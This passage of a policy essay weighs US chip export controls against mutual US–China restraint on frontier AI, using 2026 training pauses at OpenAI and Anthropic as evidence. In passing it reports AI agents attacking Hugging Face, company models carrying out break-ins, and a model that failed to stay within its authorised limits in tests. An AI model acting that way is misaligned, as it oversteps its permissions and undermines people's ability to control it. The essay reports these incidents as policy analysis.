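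He also states the premise of selective slowing almost outright. In a passage Bauschard quotes, he writes that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". That is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. His main evidence of danger is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and he says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He may mean that American companies will prevent these risks if they adopt his plan. If so, the sentence compares what Americans might do with what he expects the Chinese to do, and is little evidence of how careful either side is now.

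His limit may also be too strict. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability multiplies the computing power needed, so American companies would lose less ground than one might expect by giving some up. By the rule above, halving their computing power would shorten their lead by about three months, or half. Holding back finished models might shorten it even less, since Chinese companies learn from them. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

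### What American companies did with their lead

The pauses of 2026 are the best available evidence of how companies use a lead. According to Axios, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks in August. OpenAI says it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted outside hacking tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

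OpenAI went further in September, when it paused training of its latest models and planned to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, Anthropic paused releases and delayed training by six weeks.

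Both companies made real sacrifices. If the lead is about 26 weeks, OpenAI's August pause used up to 8 per cent of it and Anthropic's six weeks used up to 23 per cent. Evidently, the companies could take some precautions even if their Chinese rivals were not delayed any further.

However, launches continued in between. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the big training run. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, a day after announcing its paused environments. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay appeared. The new models may have been safe to release, but customers and competitors would hardly have noticed a slowdown.

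OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins or signs of unauthorised behaviour, and Anthropic's August measures followed break-ins by its own models. These cases show that companies will stop when something has gone wrong, but not that they would have stopped for longer with a bigger lead. They might have paused after Hugging Face even with a Chinese rival one month behind. Some of both companies' promises also depend on their competitors, the nearest of which are American.

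The effect of a pause also depends on what the company pauses. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from the public but didn't by itself stop OpenAI from using the model to build the next one. It therefore reduced the risk of misuse more than the risk of loss of control inside the company. The pauses in training did more to slow capability. ChinaTalk draws the same distinction and doesn't count delayed releases as pacing.

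Using the American lead to allow a longer slowdown would probably require the agreement of the American government, which treats the lead as the goal. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari, and called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to KPBS. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive. The companies would also need to agree on what to limit. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht warns that if even one major developer refuses, almost as much risk remains. Some people argue that the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating.

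By late November little had changed in Washington. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump opposed any global rules to "control or stifle" the technology, but said people had to watch it carefully. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that month that researchers would have to leave the "default path" for people to keep control.

American companies used some weeks of their lead for safety in 2026, mostly after accidents and always voluntarily. That record gives no evidence that they would use most of a longer lead for safety, as Amodei's argument for widening it requires.

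### Slowing both sides

Mutual restraint would affect practices differently from selective slowing. Chinese companies wouldn't need to give up chips that they could use for tests, and they would have less reason to rush because their rivals would be waiting too. American companies could slow down without giving up their lead. The weakness is that one side could cheat by secretly carrying on, in which case the agreement would slow only the side that kept it.

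In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), they asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. They want the means to carry out a pause but don't call for an immediate one. Leicht and Singer note that the science of verification is still young and that nobody knows yet what is technically possible.

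To deal with cheating, Amodei proposes that an agreement either have strong verification or be narrow enough that a breach wouldn't give the cheater an overwhelming military advantage. Kumari lists the steps Amodei has in mind, from bans on certain dangerous uses, through tests for acute risks and a global standards body, to limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei considers a broad limit on the pace of development much harder, because the temptation to break it could be enormous.

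The official talks are still at the early steps of cooperation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. ("Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, and that they were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Later that month he said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions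 made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

These measures could improve practices on both sides, which chip controls aren't designed to do. A warning channel, for example, would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face knew that agents had attacked it but not whose they were. But the measures don't delay any models, so they can't replace the delay that chip controls provide.

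### Leverage or distrust?

Supporters of the controls can argue that the controls make such agreements more likely. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises the Institute for Progress's report, recommends extending the American lead to gain time for managing risks and to increase American leverage in negotiations. The Shanghai conversations are good evidence that the leverage exists. Chinese companies want to get off the American lists more than anything else, and Washington could relist a company that broke a deal.

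However, chip restrictions give Washington leverage over Chinese safety practices only if it is willing to relax them. A government that wants the largest possible lead for the next three to five years can't also offer China more chips in exchange for safety tests. When Washington did allow sales of the H200, it asked for a tariff but no safety commitments. Chatham House adds that such reversals leave even America's allies unsure what it will do next. Beijing's reluctance to let its companies buy the H200 also gives little reason to think it would concede much to get more chips.

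The argument that selective slowing does harm is that a country won't cooperate on safety with a rival that is trying to hold it back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in KPBS's report what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help on frontier safety while restricting China's computing power. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that sensitive technical talks need political trust first, and that China would like Washington to remove its "containment measures". Some of the people Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word. A large American lead could also provoke hostile action. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI.

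Distrust also undermines American calls for restraint. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic published its June warning about self-improving AI days after reportedly filing to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. The article exaggerates Anthropic's request, which was that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" (quoted by Akash in *Akash's Shortform*). The suspicion also exists in the United States, where Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is asking everyone to slow down while it is winning and preparing to sell shares. Chip controls strengthen the suspicion because Amodei calls for them and for restraint in the same essay.

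siliconranch accepts that controls hamper engagement but thinks the two can coexist, partly because different organisations carry them out. siliconranch gives METR and Concordia AI as examples of groups that can build ties without having anything to do with export controls. The events of 2026 partly support this. Washington and Beijing agreed to the dialogue while the controls were in force, and the Commerce Department tightened them in the same month that Bessent praised the talks.

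But warning a rival about an incident is easy and requires little trust. An enforceable limit on the pace of AI would probably require each country to let outsiders check its data centres, and the distrust matters much more there. The controls therefore seem likely to do the most harm to the agreements that would reduce risk the most. They might still help with narrower agreements, if Washington offered to relax the controls for specific companies in return for specific steps.

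Graylin proposes a similar arrangement, in which the United States would take a few non-sensitive companies off its lists as a conditional trial, and the two countries would share a vocabulary for incidents and recognise a common set of safety tests. His precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which the American and Soviet governments signed while expecting to remain adversaries. Several people in Shanghai also suggested, unprompted, an international standard for safety tests modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sceptics object that removing companies from the lists gives away real capability in return for goodwill. Washington might reduce that risk by making published danger tests a condition of removal. Graylin thinks the more basic obstacle is that Washington lacks both the negotiators to work out such a deal and the political support to keep it.
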